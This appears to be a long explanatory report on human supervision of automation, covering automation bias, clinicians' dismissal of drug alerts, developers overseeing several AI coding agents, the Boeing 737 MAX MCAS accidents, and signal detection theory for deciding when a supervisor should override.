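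Rosbach and colleagues asked 28 pathology experts to estimate what percentage of cells were tumor cells, with and without AI help, and with and without time pressure. In 67 of the 560 estimates with AI help, the experts gave up their own assessment for a conflicting one from the AI. Switching improved the answer 29 times and replaced a correct assessment with a wrong one 38 times, or in about 7% of all estimates with AI help. Time pressure did not make these harmful switches more common, but it made the resulting errors larger.

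An expert who is unsure of her own estimate may be right to defer to a system with a good record. Jovchevski and colleagues reply that trust is excessive if it goes beyond what the system's performance warrants, however unsure the person feels. By that test, the pathology experiment is weak evidence of excessive trust, because a split of 38 to 29 could easily arise by chance.

An experiment by Klingbeil and colleagues supports them better. Players saw a partner's past choices and then decided whether to cooperate with him. Among those who had judged him very unlikely to cooperate, 6% cooperated without advice, and 44% did when advice labelled as coming from an AI encouraged it. Advice labelled as coming from a human expert had no significant effect. These players had read the evidence correctly, and many still acted against it.

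An employer needs to know which form of automation bias it is dealing with. Showing a second chlorine reading in large red figures might help a technician who never checks, but it would do little for one who sees it and assumes the software is right. Jovchevski and colleagues do not count an error as automation bias if an unreasonable workload keeps a person from evidence that is technically available. On that view, a technician who misses the second reading because of the burst main has too much work, and training on automation bias would not help her.

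Their remedy is friction, meaning design tools that make people stop and reflect before accepting a recommendation. But friction takes time. If it lengthened each interaction by 10%, the supervisor who was busy 90% of the time would be busy 99% of the time, and the average wait in her queue would rise from 18 minutes to more than three and a half hours.

### Alerts that doctors dismiss

Doctors often ignore automation instead of deferring to it. They dismiss most of the warnings that hospital prescribing software gives them about allergies, dangerous drug combinations and unusual doses. Medical researchers call a dismissal an "override" of the alert. *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance* (O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed, 2025) reviews 44 studies and estimates that clinicians dismiss 79.8% of alerts about drug interactions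 (95% confidence interval 73.0% to 86.7%).

Many of these dismissals are justified, because the patient has taken the combination safely before or the doctor already plans to monitor for the problem. O'Sullivan and colleagues found that the share of unjustified dismissals ranged from 3.2% to more than 90%. An earlier review of 23 studies, *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (2020), gives ranges for each type of alert.

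| What the alert concerns | Alerts dismissed | Dismissals judged justified |
|---|---|---|
| Drug allergy | 46–95% | 63–100% |
| Drug interaction | 56–96% | 0–95% |
| Dose | 82–97% | 44–89% |
| Kidney function | 74–97% | 27–88% |
| Risks for older patients | 2–87% | 14–57% |

The ranges are wide partly because hospitals set their software to warn about different things, and each research team used its own criteria for when dismissing an alert was justified, so no single percentage can describe how well doctors handle alerts.

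A doctor can be right about most of the alerts she dismisses and still miss many that matter. Suppose she dismisses 80 alerts out of 100 and is right about 64 of them. If the 20 she accepts are all valid, 36 alerts deserved action and she missed 16 of them, or 44%. In the 2020 review, only five studies looked at harm to patients, and all five recorded more adverse drug events from unjustified dismissals.

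Alarm fatigue, also called alert fatigue, is the usual explanation for dismissed warnings. People who see too many useless warnings stop attending to the useful ones. *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity* points out that the dismissal rate cannot prove fatigue, because a dismissal may reflect a duplicate message, a known exception or a sound clinical decision. O'Sullivan and colleagues found no consistent measure of fatigue across the studies they reviewed. Interviews give a better idea of what happens. In *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, a doctor describes opening a patient's chart for a specific purpose and seeing an alert about the patient's resuscitation status, which was important but unrelated to what the doctor was trying to do.

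The obvious remedy is to remove the alerts that doctors nearly always dismiss for good reason. The 2020 review suggests starting with those for drug allergies, duplicate drugs and drugs outside the hospital's approved list. Some useful alerts would be lost, since even a type that doctors rightly dismiss 95% of the time is useful in the other 5%. Removal protects patients only if doctors then pay more attention to the remaining alerts, and few studies have measured whether they do. Pilots cannot choose their alerts in an emergency either, and in the Boeing 737 MAX accidents the crews had to divide their attention among several at once.

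### Running several AI agents

Software developers now often start a second AI agent because they have nothing to do while the first one works. Long, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *ParallelPilot*, interviewed 14 people at a Microsoft research organization who regularly do this. Eight typically ran three sessions at once. Each person's maximum was between three and eight, except for one who sent small jobs to 20 sessions in the cloud. The idle time soon disappeared, and one developer with five or six sessions open was "pretty much always answering questions from the machine."

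The agents' questions and errors needed the quickest response, but the developers missed them most consistently. They would return to a session and find that it had been waiting for an answer, much as the drones had waited in Cummings and Mitchell's experiment. An agent that stops to ask only wastes time, but if it misunderstands its task and carries on without asking, the developer has to find the mistake herself.

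She cannot find it by reading everything. Long and colleagues cite measurements in which coding agents write about 34 to 47 tokens (word fragments) a second, compared with about 5 for an average reader. Reading what an agent writes in 10 minutes would therefore take more than an hour, and by the fan-out formula one person could barely keep up with one agent. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that reviewing the output does not reliably catch agents' errors, so checking only the finished work is not a full substitute.

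*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) reports that 83% of 203 developers said agents had reduced their workload. Yet 58% found it very or extremely demanding to keep track of changes across files, sessions or agents, and 59% said the same of understanding and reviewing code they had not written. Half of the developers both reported a lighter workload and rated at least five of ten supervision activities as very or extremely demanding. They may work fewer hours but spend a larger share of them checking. The strain of checking could be one reason people refuse fewer approval prompts as the prompts accumulate.

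The limit may be low in other office jobs too. Bedard, Kropp and colleagues surveyed 1,488 US workers for the Boston Consulting Group in *When Using AI Leads to "Brain Fry"* (2026). According to Fortune (2026), workers reported higher productivity with up to three AI tools and sharply lower productivity with four or more. But people who use four tools may have more demanding jobs, and using four tools is different from supervising four agents.

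Better displays help people keep up with several agents at once. Long and colleagues built a dashboard that shows which agents are working, which have finished and which need an answer. Sixteen developers each worked on two similar sets of six small programming tasks, one with the dashboard and one without, for up to 20 minutes per set. With the dashboard, they completed 63% more tasks per minute and ran about three agents at their busiest instead of two. They did not feel significantly more in control, or more successful at redirecting an agent that had gone wrong. They also did not have to review the code, so the extra tasks may have contained extra mistakes.

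*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) examined whether people find an agent's errors. A better interface made them faster and more confident, but not meaningfully more accurate. A supervisor with such an interface might reasonably feel ready to take on another agent, and would then miss the same share of errors in more work.

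## Boeing 737 MAX: an override procedure pilots could not use in time

Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea on October 29, 2018, and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed southeast of Addis Ababa on March 10, 2019. Both aircraft were nearly new Boeing 737 MAX 8s, and all 346 people on board the two flights died. On each flight, a faulty sensor led an automatic function called MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly. The pilots had undisputed authority to stop MCAS, and they had a published procedure and working switches for doing so. The evening before the first accident, a different crew had the same fault in the same Lion Air aircraft and landed safely.

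### How MCAS worked

The 737 MAX has larger engines than the model before it. At a high angle of attack, the angle at which the wings meet the oncoming air, the engines and their housings tend to push the nose up further. If the angle grows too large, the wings stall, or lose lift. Boeing added MCAS, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System, to push the nose down in that situation by tilting the stabilizer, the horizontal surface of the tail. The stabilizer's setting, or trim, runs from 0 units (fully nose down) to 17 (fully nose up).

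NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process*, which came out in September 2019, describes the version that Boeing first delivered:

1. MCAS became active when a pilot was flying by hand, the flaps were up, and the measured angle of attack was above a threshold.
2. It then moved the stabilizer toward nose down, for up to about 10 seconds at a time on these flights.
3. The pilot could stop or reverse the movement with electric trim switches on the control wheel.
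4. If he used them and the measured angle was still too high, MCAS started again five seconds after he let go.

The aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS relied on only one at a time. If that sensor gave a false high reading, the reading stayed high whatever the pilot did, so MCAS kept reactivating.

Undoing an activation also took longer than the activation itself. On flight 610, MCAS once ran for six seconds and lowered the trim from about 6.2 to 4.7 units. The captain had to press his switches for about eight seconds to restore it. MCAS was therefore moving the stabilizer by about 0.25 units a second, and the captain by about 0.2. If MCAS runs for a seconds and the pilot then trims for p seconds, the trim changes by

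0.2p − 0.25a.

To fully reverse an MCAS activation, the pilot must trim nose-up for 1.25 times as long as MCAS ran, or about 12.5 seconds for a 10-second activation. A shorter press leaves some of the nose-down trim in place and still starts the five-second countdown to the next activation.

### The controls for stopping it

Pilots could resist MCAS by pulling on the control column. This moved the elevators, smaller surfaces hinged to the back of the stabilizer, and held the nose up for a while, but it left the stabilizer where it was. Pilots could move the stabilizer back with the trim switches, but only until MCAS started again.

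To stop MCAS for good, pilots had to use the procedure for a runaway stabilizer, meaning one that moves when it should not. The procedure required them to hold the column firmly, disconnect the autopilot and automatic throttle, and set two switches between the seats to "cutout". They then had to trim by hand, turning a wheel beside the seats that is mechanically linked to the stabilizer.

The cutout switches disconnected the electric trim motor from both the automation and the pilots' own trim switches. Pilots who used the cutout switches before correcting the trim therefore lost the easiest way to correct it. No switch turned off MCAS alone, which is a serious weakness in directability.

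The hand wheel could then be very hard to turn. When the stabilizer pushes the nose down and the pilot pulls back on the column to hold it up, the stabilizer and elevator work against each other, and the air presses hard on the stabilizer. This load grows roughly with the square of airspeed, so at the 367 knots flight 302 reached, it is about 2.4 times as large as at the 238 knots its crew had selected. Easing off the column would have made the wheel easier to turn, but the nose would have dropped, and the aircraft was close to the ground.

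Extending the flaps also kept MCAS from acting. But the manuals did not mention MCAS, so pilots had no reason to think of this.

### What Boeing assumed about pilots

Boeing knew that MCAS might activate when it should not. It rated this hazard as "major", a category below "hazardous" and "catastrophic". Boeing based the rating on assumptions allowed by guidance from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator. It assumed that pilots would easily recognize the resulting movement, counter it without exceptional skill or strength, and immediately trim away the force on the column. It also assumed that if the movement continued, pilots would recognize a runaway stabilizer and follow the procedure from memory.

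These assumptions affected the design. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), an investigation by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, points out that Boeing's hazard rating did not call for a second sensor. Boeing therefore relied on the pilots to protect the aircraft if its single sensor failed. Boeing's KC-46 tanker for the US Air Force has a version of MCAS that uses two sensors.

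In its documents, Boeing put a typical pilot's reaction time at about four seconds and called a reaction slower than 10 seconds catastrophic. The 10-second figure came from a simulator scenario that a Boeing test pilot flew. With a median of four seconds and the wider spread used earlier for the crane supervisors (σ = 0.6), about 6% of responses would take more than 10 seconds.

If 6% of crews respond too slowly, the risk is far too high for an aircraft. Regulators generally accept a major failure about once in 100,000 flight hours, but a catastrophic one only about once in a billion. If a fault occurred as often as the major category allows and 6% of crews responded too slowly, a catastrophe would follow about once in 1.7 million hours, some 600 times as often as the limit for catastrophic failures. The spread of reaction times is an assumption, but the example illustrates why a typical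 reaction time alone cannot justify the lower rating.

Boeing tested pilots' reactions in a simulator by moving the stabilizer as MCAS would. The pilots saw the trim wheel turn, felt the column grow heavy and watched the nose drop. But Boeing did not simulate the sensor failure that could cause MCAS to do this. On the accident flights, the failed sensor's bad readings also set off the stick shaker, which noisily vibrates the column to warn of a stall, and made the captain's airspeed and altitude readings disagree with the first officer's. Those crews had to diagnose several problems that seemed unrelated, while the simulator pilots had only one. The NTSB concluded that Boeing had not adequately considered how multiple alerts could affect pilots' responses.

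Some Boeing employees had raised relevant concerns about MCAS. In December 2015, an engineer asked in an email whether it was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. In June 2016, after Boeing had given MCAS more authority, a test pilot found that it counteracted his attempts to trim the aircraft. The same engineer wanted Boeing to investigate. Another engineer asked what would happen with a faulty sensor, and a colleague wrongly replied that MCAS would shut down immediately. Boeing later told the House committee that its experts had considered repeated activation and seen no need for a redesign, because crews could manage it with well-understood techniques.

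### The flight that landed

On October 28, mechanics in Denpasar, Indonesia, replaced the Lion Air aircraft's left angle-of-attack sensor. The replacement read about 21 degrees too high, but their installation test did not reveal the error. On the next flight, to Jakarta, the stick shaker came on at takeoff and stayed on throughout the flight, and MCAS began pushing the nose down after the pilots raised the flaps.

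The captain countered MCAS several times with his trim switches before the crew noticed that the aircraft was trimming itself. An off-duty pilot was also in the cockpit to help. The captain used the cutout switches to cut power to the electric trim, restored it, saw the problem return almost immediately, and cut the power again. This confirmed that he had found the right control, though he had never heard of MCAS. The crew worked through three checklists and trimmed by hand for the rest of the flight.

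After landing, they reported a warning light and the disagreeing speed and altitude readings, but not the stick shaker or their use of the cutout switches. Mechanics cleaned an electrical connector and flushed air-pressure lines, then released the aircraft. The next crew, on flight 610, did not learn that the aircraft had been pushing its nose down or that the cutout switches had solved the problem.

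### Lion Air 610

The stick shaker came on again at takeoff the next morning. MCAS first activated when the flaps came up, and the captain pressed his trim switches about 11 seconds later. By then he had asked for the flaps to be extended, and the extended flaps kept MCAS off for the next few minutes. The crew could not know why the problem had eased. During those minutes, the first officer spent 72 seconds looking for the unreliable airspeed checklist, and the flaps came up again.

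MCAS then activated more than 20 times in six minutes. The captain countered it each time and usually brought the trim back to around 5.5 units. The first officer was reading the airspeed checklist and answering air traffic controllers, who kept assigning new headings. Neither pilot identified a runaway stabilizer. The captain could override each activation without knowing its cause, but he had to keep doing so for as long as the aircraft flew.

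He then asked the first officer to take over. In the last minute, MCAS ran for about 23 seconds. The first officer needed to trim for about 29 seconds to undo that, by the formula above, but he pressed the switches for only about 10, in short bursts. The trim fell from 5.4 units to 0.3. Shortly before the aircraft hit the water, the first officer was pulling on the column with 93 pounds of force.

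The crew on this flight had not diagnosed the problem, and other alerts led them toward the wrong checklist. Time was a lesser obstacle, because the captain kept the aircraft under control for more than five minutes and setting the cutout switches takes a second or two.

### Ethiopian 302

EAIB's *Investigation Report on Accident to the B737-MAX8 Reg. ET-AVJ* (2022), the final report of Ethiopia's accident investigators, gives a second-by-second account of the later flight. The left sensor failed just after liftoff, and its reading jumped to 74.5 degrees while the right one read about 15. The captain engaged the autopilot on the third attempt. It used the false data, lowered the nose to gain speed, and disconnected after 32 seconds.

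| Time since MCAS first activated | What happened | Trim afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 0 seconds | MCAS runs for nine seconds | 2.1 units |
| 14 seconds | The captain trims up for two seconds | 2.3 |
| 22 seconds | MCAS runs again, until the captain trims up for nine seconds | 2.3 |
| 38 seconds | The crew sets the switches to cutout | 2.3 |
| 43 seconds | MCAS tries to run, but the stabilizer does not move | 2.3 |
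| 1 minute 47 seconds | The first officer tries to trim by hand and reports that it is not working | 2.3 |
| 3 minutes 11 seconds | The crew has restored the power and trims up twice, very briefly | 2.3 |
| 3 minutes 21 seconds | MCAS runs for five seconds | 1.0 |
| 3 minutes 44 seconds | The recordings end | |

The first officer suggested using the cutout switches. The crew had noticed the problem, diagnosed it, decided what to do and acted within 38 seconds. That was fast for people with a stick shaker and a ground-proximity warning going off, but much slower than Boeing had assumed. The switches worked as intended, since the automated system's next activation did not move the stabilizer.

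But the trim had been at 4.6 units before MCAS first ran. The captain's nine seconds of trimming offset the second activation but almost none of the first. With the motor disconnected, both pilots had to pull on the column, with an average force of 94 pounds, while the aircraft kept accelerating. The first officer gave up on the hand wheel within about nine seconds. When the crew restored the power, probably to get their electric trim back, they also re-enabled MCAS.

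### Which conditions held

The crews had the same formal authority and almost the same controls, but their circumstances differed.

| Condition | Lion Air, October 28 | Lion Air 610 | Ethiopian 302 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to act | Enough | Enough until the last minute | Little, and less as speed rose |
| Sight of the system's state | Partial: the crew saw the trim moving | Poor: they did not identify the runaway | Partial: they identified the trim problem but did not reduce thrust |
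| Skill | Enough to trim by hand to the destination | Uneven: the captain countered MCAS, the first officer did not | In dispute |
| Spare attention | Some, with a third pilot to help | Little | Very little |
| Backing from the organization | Weak: no information about MCAS | Weak: no word of the previous crew's remedy | Partial: written warnings after the first accident |

The pilots' authority to override MCAS had weak backing because of decisions others had made long before takeoff about what to put in the manuals, what to test and what to write in a maintenance log. Nothing suggests that fear of punishment held any of these pilots back. MCAS had no indicator of its own, and the alert for conflicting readings from the two sensors was not working on the Lion Air aircraft. MCAS therefore fits Dekker and Woods's description of automation that is wrong, strong and silent.

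The reaction times also show the limits of testing a pilot's response to one activation against a single threshold. The captains used electric trim 11 and 14 seconds after the first activation began, both longer than the 10 seconds that Boeing had called catastrophic. Both aircraft survived that activation, partly because the pilots had already begun to pull on the column. The danger came from repeated activations, each of which required another response from pilots who were more tired or had less height to spare.

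### Who could have saved flight 302

Investigators disagree about how far the Ethiopian crew contributed to the crash. The EAIB names only MCAS as the probable cause, and all the contributing factors it lists also concern MCAS. According to AirInsight, an aviation website, the EAIB's report also faults Boeing for leaving MCAS out of the operating and flight manuals and for not telling airlines about it early enough.

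The NTSB agreed that MCAS belonged in the probable cause but wanted the Ethiopian report to add that the crew could have kept the aircraft controllable by using electric trim and thrust correctly under existing procedures. In *Accident du Boeing 737 immatriculé ET-AVJ et exploité par Ethiopian Airlines*, the BEA, the French air accident investigation agency that had helped analyze the flight recorders, accepted the Ethiopian findings on MCAS but asked for a fuller analysis of what the pilots did, especially before MCAS first activated.

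The BEA lists many problems with the crew's response. When the stick shaker came on, they should have disconnected the automatic throttle and left the autopilot off, but the captain kept trying to engage it. The pilots did not discuss what was wrong, and they most probably never saw the message that their airspeed readings disagreed. The captain used too little electric trim, and nobody reduced the thrust, which stayed near its takeoff setting. The BEA believes that the excess speed and the poor trim together made the forces on both the column and the hand wheel unmanageable. The first officer, who had only 361 hours of flying experience, seemed overwhelmed from the moment the stick shaker started.

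The arithmetic supports the BEA on trim. If the trim motor ran as fast as on the Lion Air flight, holding the switches for about 12 more seconds before the crew cut the power would have returned the stabilizer to 4.6 units. MCAS could not have interfered while the captain held the switches down. Crews who later flew the scenario in Boeing's engineering simulator found it instinctive to keep trimming while the column felt heavy, but recognized that so much trimming is unusual in normal flight. They also knew about the accident, so their reactions are weak evidence of what a surprised crew would do.

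Both the sensor fault and the pilots' actions contributed to the high thrust. The automatic throttle should have reduced power after takeoff, but the false sensor reading led a computer to stop sending it valid commands. No alert warned the pilots, and the display kept showing "ARM" instead of "N1". They could still have pulled the thrust levers back, particularly once the overspeed warning sounded, and the procedure required them to disconnect the automatic throttle. But the fault that made the hand wheel necessary also helped make it unusable by keeping thrust high.

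The crew may have had more information than the Lion Air pilots. On November 7, 2018, the FAA ordered airlines to add a warning about repeated nose-down trim to the flight manual. The warning emphasized that pilots should set the switches to cutout and leave them there for the rest of the flight. It mentioned that pilots could relieve the column forces with electric trim before using the cutout switches, but did not require this. Ethiopian Airlines sent out the new information through a document system called Logipad, which, as the BEA points out, did not let the airline check that pilots had read and understood it. The first officer's suggestion is consistent with his having read the warning, but restoring the power went against it.

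The investigators disagree about why the sensor failed. According to Fear of Landing's *Controversy Surrounds Final Report on Ethiopian flight 302*, the Ethiopian report attributes the failure to an unexplained electrical fault, while the NTSB, relying on tests by Collins Aerospace, thinks something hit the sensor, most likely a bird. The cause matters for Boeing's and the airline's reputations but hardly for the override, since the pilots faced the same false reading either way. Aviation Week's *Ethiopian-Led 737 MAX Probe Ignores Human Factors Issues* reports that some people involved in the inquiry thought the crew's performance played an even greater role than the design errors.

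If the Ethiopian account is complete, the override was close to a formality, because the crew used the switches as instructed and then could not turn the trim wheel. In the American and French view, the pilots had effective means of control for at least the first 38 seconds, but only if they trimmed fully before cutting power to the trim motor and kept their speed down. An override that depends on doing several things in the right order, during several alarms, gives real authority only to some crews.

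The NTSB argued in 2019 that Boeing should not have counted on crews to respond as it assumed, and in 2022 that the crew could have recovered. These views are compatible because a designer has to consider how often ordinary pilots would recover, not just whether one crew could have. Of the three crews known to have faced the fault, one landed. In the terms the NRC uses for nuclear plants, the recovery action was feasible, but nobody had shown that it was reliable.

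Three flights are too few to estimate a success rate, and the crew that landed had an extra pilot. But Boeing had even less evidence when it rated the hazard, because it had never tested pilots with the whole set of alerts.

### The redesign and the rules

Regulators around the world grounded the 737 MAX in March 2019. The FAA let it fly again in November 2020, after Boeing had changed MCAS in three main ways:

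- MCAS compares both sensors and shuts off for the rest of the flight if they differ by more than 5.5 degrees.
- It activates only once each time the angle of attack becomes too high.
- It cannot move the stabilizer so far that the pilot is unable to hold the nose up with the column alone.

The sensors differed by about 21 degrees on the Lion Air flights and by up to 59 degrees on Ethiopian 302, so the first change would have prevented MCAS from acting on any of these flights. The other changes protect against faults that the comparison misses. Together, the changes mostly reduce the need for an override instead of requiring pilots to override faster. If MCAS does act wrongly, a pilot can keep control by pulling back on the control column, without diagnosing the fault.

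The FAA also required simulator training, new checklists and a working alert for when the sensors disagree. But a failed sensor can still set off the stick shaker and corrupt the airspeed reading on one side, and pilots who use the cutout switches still have only the hand wheel to trim the plane. In December 2022, Congress ordered Boeing to add another source of angle-of-attack data and a way to silence false stall and overspeed warnings, on a schedule tied to the approval of a later model, the 737 MAX 10.

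In 2019 the NTSB made seven recommendations, which went beyond MCAS. It asked the FAA to make Boeing reconsider every 737 MAX safety assessment that assumed pilots would respond immediately and correctly, taking into account all the alerts that might accompany the fault. It wanted other manufacturers of US-certified airliners to do the same, and the FAA to alert foreign regulators to the problem. It also asked for validated methods for testing assumptions about pilots, and rules requiring their use. The last recommendations were for design standards for systems that show pilots which problem to deal with first, and then a requirement for such systems. The NTSB had found similar confusion in the loss of Air France flight 447 in 2009, when a stream of failure messages did not help the crew work out what had happened.

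US law now addresses response times more directly. In December 2020, Congress told the FAA to require manufacturers to consider "realistic pilot response times" when they assess significant changes to an existing airliner design, and to give the agency the data and assumptions behind each assessment. In 2024, the FAA revised its main rule on the safety of aircraft systems. The revised rule requires that crews receive information about unsafe conditions that enables them to take timely corrective action.

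Neither text sets a minimum response time, unlike Germany's 30-minute rule for nuclear plants. A single minimum would be hard to set for aircraft, because some faults leave only seconds to respond and others leave hours. A manufacturer may still count on pilots as a safeguard, but it has to justify the response time it assumes. For MCAS, a fair test of that assumption would have included a failed sensor, every alert it caused, repeated activations, and pilots who did not know what was coming.

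## When to override, and what penalties for false alarms do

Fear of punishment apparently played no part in the 737 MAX accidents, but it could hold back the technician at the waterworks. Suppose her employer buys a second chlorine sensor so that she can see when the two readings disagree. Sensors always disagree a little, even when the dose is right, so she has to choose how large a gap justifies halting the dosing. As she chooses, she remembers the colleague who lost his bonus over an unnecessary stop.

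Whatever gap she chooses, each dose ends in one of four ways.

| | She halts the dose | She lets it through |
|---|---|---|
| The dose is faulty | Hit | Miss |
| The dose is sound | False alarm | Correct acceptance |

### Sensitivity and criterion

Signal detection theory, the source of the sensitivity measure (d′) in Douer and Meyer's model, treats evidence as a number that varies from case to case. In its simplest version, the gaps between the sensors' readings on sound doses follow a bell curve, and the gaps on faulty doses follow an identical curve further to the right. Sensitivity is the distance between the two peaks, in standard deviations. The criterion is the gap beyond which the technician halts the dosing. If she requires a larger gap, she raises fewer false alarms but misses more faulty doses. As long as the curves overlap, no criterion avoids both errors.

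Her record can reveal her sensitivity. If z converts a proportion into standard deviations on a bell curve, then

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate).

OECS, an encyclopedia of cognitive science, gives the example of two people who take a memory test for faces. One recognizes 84% of the faces he saw earlier and mistakes 16% of the new faces for old ones. The other recognizes 98% of the old faces but also mistakes half of the new ones for old. The first gets 84% of the answers right and the second 74%, but both have a sensitivity of about 2, meaning they are about equally able to tell old faces from new. The second person needs less evidence before he says a face is familiar. An employer who looked only at the share of correct answers would send him for memory training he doesn't need.

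Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, propose using signal detection theory to study people who supervise AI. They argue that oversight must detect errors reliably to reduce risk, and they count unfair outputs as errors along with inaccurate ones. Unfairness is harder to score because someone must first choose a standard of fairness. If a supervisor overrides hiring software because it shortlists too few women, the override is a hit under a standard that requires equal shortlisting rates, but it could be a false alarm under one that requires only equal treatment of equally qualified applicants. Two equally able supervisors could therefore have different hit rates because they disagree about fairness.

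Later work applies the same distinction to the design of AI tools. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) argues that people using two kinds of AI support can perform equally well while applying different thresholds and making different mistakes. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) studies language models that accept or reject recommendations. A detailed account of how somebody reached a recommendation could lower the model's sensitivity by making errors harder to catch, or shift its criterion by changing how suspicious it is. The paper reports a shift in the criterion.

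### The best criterion

The technician should halt a dose if letting it through would do more expected harm than stopping it. Let p be the share of doses that are faulty, C<sub>M</sub> the cost of a miss and C<sub>F</sub> the cost of a false alarm, and let correct decisions cost nothing. If the gap she sees is L times as likely on a faulty dose as on a sound one, she should halt the dosing when

L × p × C<sub>M</sub> > (1 − p) × C<sub>F</sub>.

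L therefore has to exceed

β* = (1 − p)/p × C<sub>F</sub>/C<sub>M</sub>,

which is the odds that the dose is sound, multiplied by the cost of a false alarm relative to a miss. Maniscalco, Charles and Peters (2024), in *Optimal metacognitive decision strategies in signal detection theory*, give a general version that allows for rewards as well as costs. If the curve for sound doses is centered on zero, the best cutoff is

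d′/2 + ln β*/d′.

The first term is the midpoint between the two curves. The second term raises the cutoff when faults are rare or false alarms are heavily penalized, and lowers it when misses are heavily penalized.

Suppose that 1% of doses are faulty, d′ is 2, a miss costs the waterworks 100 and a false alarm costs 1. Then β* is 99 × 0.01 = 0.99, and the cutoff is 0.995, almost exactly the midpoint, because the rarity of faults and the high cost of missing one nearly cancel out. With this cutoff, the technician catches about 84% of faulty doses and halts 16% of sound ones.

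In 10,000 doses, she would stop 84 of the 100 faulty ones and 1,583 of the 9,900 sound ones. Only one override in 20 would be necessary, but this criterion gives the waterworks the lowest expected cost, about 0.32 per dose, compared with 1 if nobody supervised the software.

Now suppose a false alarm costs the technician ten times as much as it costs the waterworks, because of the bonus, and she minds a miss exactly as much as the waterworks does. For her, β* is 9.9 and the best cutoff is about 2.15. Her hit rate falls to 44% and her false-alarm rate to 1.6%. The expected cost to the waterworks rises to 0.57 per dose.

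The technician's record now looks much better because more than one in five of her overrides is necessary. A manager who counted unnecessary stops would conclude that the penalty had worked. Maniscalco and colleagues stress that a criterion can be optimal only for a stated goal, and her new criterion is optimal for protecting her bonus.

### Why training cannot replace better incentives

Training and clearer displays raise sensitivity, while rewards and penalties move the criterion. The waterworks could respond to the missed faults by training its technician until her d′ reaches 2.5.

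| Sensitivity | Her cost for a false alarm | Hits | False alarms | Waterworks' cost per dose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Same as the waterworks' | 84% | 16% | 0.32 |
| 2 | Ten times the waterworks' | 44% | 1.6% | 0.57 |
| 2.5 | Same as the waterworks' | 90% | 11% | 0.21 |
| 2.5 | Ten times the waterworks' | 63% | 1.5% | 0.38 |

The training helps in both cases, but a trained technician who fears for her bonus still costs the waterworks more than an untrained one who does not. Her sensitivity would have to reach about 2.7 to offset the penalty. Removing the penalty might also be cheaper than a training course.

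In practice the two are harder to separate. A course on what an overdose does to people may also change how much evidence a technician demands, and a supervisor who decides that overriding is never worth the trouble may stop looking closely.

### A successful override removes the proof that it was needed

A manager who wants to penalize only unnecessary stops must know which stops were unnecessary. If the technician lets an overdose through, residents complain and a laboratory confirms the fault. But if she halts the dosing in time, the water stays normal, as it would have if nothing had been wrong, so a correct stop can look just like a false alarm.

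The successful override on the Lion Air flight before the first 737 MAX crash also left little proof. The crew did not report it, and the mechanics saw an aircraft that had landed safely with some readings that didn't match.

Lost proof also affects the best criterion for someone who may face a penalty. Suppose that every override without proof costs the technician F, and that a share u of her hits leave no proof. On average, a hit then costs her uF, so catching a fault saves her only C<sub>M</sub> − uF, where C<sub>M</sub> is now what a miss costs her personally. Her threshold becomes

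β* = (1 − p)/p × F/(C<sub>M</sub> − uF).

As uF approaches C<sub>M</sub>, the threshold for overriding rises without limit. If none of her correct overrides can be proven right, and her employer penalizes an unproven override as severely as a miss, she does best never to override, however strong the evidence.

It also becomes difficult to measure how well she tells faulty doses from sound ones. According to OECS, estimating this sensitivity requires results from both kinds of case. An employer who learns about misses but cannot sort the overrides into hits and false alarms can't calculate the hit rate or the false-alarm rate.

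An employer can preserve some of the proof. The waterworks could keep the sensor readings from every stop, have someone test both sensors the next morning, and calculate what the software would have done next. This would reveal a drifting sensor but perhaps not a brief software error that leaves no trace. Preserving proof is easier when the software needs a person's approval to act, because the rejected proposal stays on file for somebody else to examine.

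### Supervising with the help of an alarm

Many supervisors look at a process only when an automatic alarm goes off, so the alarm's criterion is added to their own. Designers usually set an alarm to give the best balance of detections and false alarms for the alarm alone. Sorkin and Woods (1985), in *Systems with Human Monitors*, modeled the alarm and the person as two detectors that receive partly overlapping, noisy evidence. They showed that the usual setting is not the best one for the two together, and that overall performance depended heavily on how the alarm's setting interacted with the person's strategy.

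Suppose an alarm at the waterworks has a d′ of 2, the technician checks only the doses it flags, and her own evidence is independent of the alarm's and equally good. If the designer sets the cutoff at 0.995, which is best for the alarm alone, she never sees the 16% of faults that the alarm misses. If she makes the best use of her own evidence, the expected cost is about 0.25 per dose. With a cutoff of 0.5, the alarm flags 31% of sound doses instead of 16%, but it misses only 7% of faults. She can dismiss most of the extra false alarms, so the expected cost falls to 0.22.

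The second setting also nearly doubles the number of doses she has to check. It is better only if each extra check is less than about a fifth as bad as a false alarm. A technician dealing with a burst main may not have time for the extra checks, and if the extra alarms tire her, her sensitivity will fall. Sorkin and Woods therefore concluded that designers could greatly improve the whole system by setting the alarm to suit the person's workload.

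### When faults are rare

People demand more evidence when the thing they are looking for is rare. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* describes a mock baggage-screening task in which the miss rate was four times as high when 1% of the bags contained a target as when 50% did. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* cites miss rates of up to 30% for radiologists and 95% for airport screeners.

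Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications between searches in which 1% to 30% of the images contained a target and searches in which about half did. When targets were rare, the searchers' criterion shifted toward reporting no target by an average of 1.8 standard deviations, and their sensitivity did not change significantly. Smaller studies tended to find larger shifts, so the average may be too high, but the direction was very consistent.

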